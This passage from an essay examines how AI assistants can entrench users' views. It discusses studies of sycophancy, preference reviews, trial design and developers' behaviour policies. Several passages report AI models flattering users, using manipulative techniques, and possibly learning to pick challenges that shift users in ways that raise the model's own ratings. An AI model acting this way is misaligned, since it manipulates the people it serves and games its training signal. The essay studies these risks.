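| How the 100 people use the AIs | Product | Lock-in? |
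|---|---|---|
| All use one AI | 1.2 | Yes |
| A third of them use each of three AIs | 0.4 | No |
| All use three AIs and divide their trust among them | 1.2 | Yes |
| All use three AIs and trust each as much as before | 3.6 | Yes |

If everybody consults all three, each AI learns from people whom the others have influenced, and the three behave like one. The same would happen if they trained on each other's output. A user who checks an answer with three chatbots may therefore gain less than she thinks, and counting their agreement as three separate confirmations makes the problem worse. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) addresses a related tension between the accuracy that several AI advisers can add and the pressure to conform to them.

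Competition also rewards companies for building what people choose. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people choose between a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, they chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So some people want a less flattering product, but a company seeking the largest market share would not build it.

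### Asking for her view first

An assistant could ask its user what she thinks before it answers. She would then have to form her own view, which she could compare with the reply. But recent experiments give little reason to think this makes people much harder to influence. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people recorded their belief about a claim or an opinion on a slider, read an AI's response and then used the slider again. Their answers still shifted, most when the response was detailed and moderately confident.

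*Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of a conversation in which an AI argues people out of conspiracy theories. In one version, people rated their belief before explaining it, to commit them to a number early. Their ratings fell by about 10 points from about 82, and the data were almost nine times more likely if the order made no difference than if it did. But people in the other versions also gave a rating before the AI started arguing, so the experiment shows that the order of rating and explaining hardly matters. It did not test whether stating a view helps compared with not stating one.

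People may not insist on their own opinion even after writing it out carefully. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political statements, listed their reasons and wrote a full paragraph about each. An AI then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and the researchers asked people to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, usually very lightly. As the title indicates, readers got a distorted idea of what the writers thought, so people were accepting text that did not represent them well, though some may have found nothing to correct.

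The first view may also be influenced by AI. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) studied a stricter version of the idea, in which students justify their decisions about AI writing suggestions. Each student wrote a first draft before the experiment began, and in 59 of 129 responses, students reported having used AI for it. In the experiment with sad and happy faces, people answered before seeing the classifier's response, but their first answers still drifted towards its bias.

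Warnings have had mixed results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before a conversation offered some protection. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them had no detectable effect, probably because the conspiracy conversations worked mainly through evidence. People may resist an AI they suspect of having a motive, but a warning doesn't weaken good evidence. We can't infer much from either result about entrenchment, in which the assistant isn't trying to persuade anyone.

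### Reviewing stored preferences

An assistant could show its user what it has stored about her and let her correct it. Like faster updating, this acts on step 1, but with less noise, because she can say which changes she means. The model by Tomašev and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how often she would need to review what is stored, assuming that α is 0.5, the other settings are the defaults, and each review makes the assistant's picture match her current values exactly.

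| Time between reviews | Her average lag behind the world, in steps |
|---|---|
| No reviews | 120 |
| 50 steps | About 103 |
| 10 steps | About 65 |
| 1 step | 20 |

An occasional review does little, because the old pull returns within a few steps. If the influence is strong, she has moved only slightly away from the picture by then. Yearly reviews of an assistant that influences her every day might therefore be almost useless, although nobody knows how long a step lasts in reality.

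These figures also assume that she reads the list and corrects it. Since people left 77% of the AI's paragraphs about their own opinions untouched, many would probably approve a page of stored preferences without thinking. Even an accurate review records what she wants now, including anything the assistant has taught her to want, so it can correct outdated records but can't reverse changes the assistant has already made to her preferences. The attention a review requires might be easier to justify after a divorce or a move abroad, when old records are least reliable, than on a fixed date.

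### Less sycophancy

Flattery reinforces the loop by confirming what the user already thinks and by winning ratings that encourage developers to train for more of it. Reducing flattery is attractive because almost nobody defends it in principle, but doing so lowers user approval.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective chatbot, an ordinary one and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. People rated how respectful each chatbot seemed on a five-point scale, giving the objective version 3.66 and the most sycophantic one 4.47. Ratings of the ordinary version did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic ones. Although they rated the objective version lower, people did not have shorter conversations with it, averaging 3.57 exchanges compared with 3.28 for the most sycophantic one.

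In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people who had talked to a sycophantic model rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher, though a short conversation may not show whether people would come back. A developer who removes the flattery might therefore lose users to one who keeps it, and would get worse ratings. This makes removing flattery hard to combine with training on approval, which would tend to bring it back.

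Reducing sycophancy also wouldn't end entrenchment by itself. In the equations of Tomašev and colleagues, sycophancy affects how often people use a badly fitting assistant, but not how far the assistant holds them back. But a user can at least notice when an honest assistant no longer fits her.

### Measuring the influence

The loop also affects user ratings, so they can't be used to judge any of these remedies. Random assignment gives better evidence, and a company can use it without withholding the whole assistant. For some randomly chosen users, it could switch off memory, or move the AI's summary down the page, as in the search experiment. This would isolate the effect of one feature with little inconvenience to users.

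Detecting small effects requires large trials. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.4, like the shift towards personal values in the study of advice on dilemmas, takes about 100 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,400 per group, and an effect that small would still matter if it accumulated or affected a whole country. A large AI company could run a trial of that size in an afternoon, but most universities would struggle to pay for one.

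A trial can show that people changed without showing whether the change was good. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tries to add a standard by using deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens study and discuss an issue before giving their opinions. It randomly assigned people to discuss the same policy proposals with different AI models, then compared the resulting shifts with those in the polls. It included a control group because half of the twelve topics were about chatbots, and just using one might teach people something relevant. The comparison can show whether people moved towards what informed citizens concluded. But it relies on deliberation being a good guide, and the organizers of a poll choose what its participants read.

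It would also help to know how often models try to influence people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that earlier experiments did not track how often models used manipulative techniques, or whether those techniques caused people to change their minds. Most of that research also concerned public policy and took place in Britain or the United States. Personalized messages were much more persuasive in one study but only slightly more persuasive in another.

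Entrenchment takes longer to detect than persuasion, so researchers would need panels that ask the same people the same questions for years. Separating lasting changes from temporary ones takes at least three rounds, as in the American data that Vaisey and Kiley used. Ideally, the panels would begin before people adopt an assistant. Many participants would drop out, as most did in the year-long study of Character.AI users. After four years, the results would also describe models that nobody used any more.

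Researchers outside the companies also need usage data. Without it, Wang and colleagues had to simulate their users, and Qiu and colleagues relied on logs from a site that mirrored ChatGPT. A company knows who used which version, when it changed and how people rated it, but releasing raw conversations would expose very private matters. As a compromise, outsiders could design the trial and fix the analysis in advance, while the company runs the trial and shares only group totals. The outsiders would then have to trust the company to run it properly, unless someone could audit the data.

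### What the laboratories' policies promise

The main developers have published documents describing how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. It says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and consider their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. Claude should avoid flattery and should not encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Claude can give a person emotional support while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to.

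Endorsement on reflection addresses dependence more directly than a rule about satisfying users would, but it has the weakness described earlier, that a system may have changed the person who does the reflecting. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to avoid paternalism and, by default, to keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself. Neither rule would stop an assistant from entrenching someone's old view just by serving it well.

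The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* aims to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible, which it explains largely as letting people use and customize the tool as they need. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" but give critical feedback when appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that models should follow a chain of command, consisting of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and should not pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. OpenAI cites respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom as one reason. It updated the Spec again on 18 August 2026, and the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mainly concern teenagers' relationships with chatbots, questions with false premises, and honesty about what a model can do.

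Autonomy in this sense protects a user's freedom to get what she asks for, a freedom the woman with the outdated view of privacy already has.

OpenAI measures whether its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts covering 225 of the Spec's clauses. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times, and an answer passes if its median grade is at least 6 out of 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur.

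The test covers answers in short conversations, with fewer than three prompts per clause. A model could pass on every prompt and still slowly change what its users want. Anthropic has also looked for harmful influence in real conversations, but could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. Both methods measure the assistant's conduct, which a company can control and correct. Measuring how users change would require the trials and panels described above.

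### If diversifying is also a kind of shaping

An assistant that shows its user unfamiliar subjects or argues with her opinions is also influencing her. One objection to these remedies is therefore that, if influence is the problem, they only replace one influence with another that the developer prefers.

Some influence on people's preferences is unavoidable. A news digest has to include something, and in the recommender simulations by Carroll and colleagues, even random recommendations changed people's preferences. But not all influence is equally bad. An assistant that entrenches a user's view makes it harder for her to find out why she might give it up, while one that shows her the opposing case leaves her free to reject it, and she can keep her view with better reasons. *Just the Facts* found that an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs far less when it was instructed to persuade people without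 evidence or reasoned argument. Most of the influence in those conversations therefore came through evidence and arguments that people could check for themselves.

Whoever selects the facts still has power over the result, so evidence is not a complete defence. This objection is strongest when a developer has already decided where people should end up. If a company decided that everyone should read 20% politics and 20% science, it would move people towards a single mixture, much as the fixed supply of real pictures did in the simulated loop by Wei and colleagues. When Tomašev and colleagues added a set of developer-defined values to their model, those values also pulled everyone towards the same centre and reduced the differences between subcultures, even when people had little influence on one another. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that principles that vary with context might avoid this.

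Another danger arises in training if developers reward an assistant for challenges that later raise its ratings. This gives it an incentive to choose challenges that change people in ways that favor it. A challenge is safer if the assistant's reward does not depend on how the user responds.

Who controls the challenges also matters, so in *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In*, alfielamerton advises against remedies that suppress disagreement or put a central authority in charge of content. A company with complete control over a recommender may use it for profit, and a remedy that gave the company more control could increase the risk of lock-in. Users could instead decide how much unfamiliar material they want, see why an item appears and switch the feature off. Someone who asked each month for the best case against her view of privacy would be directing the influence herself. But most people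 would probably never open the settings, so the company's default would still determine how often they saw an opposing view.
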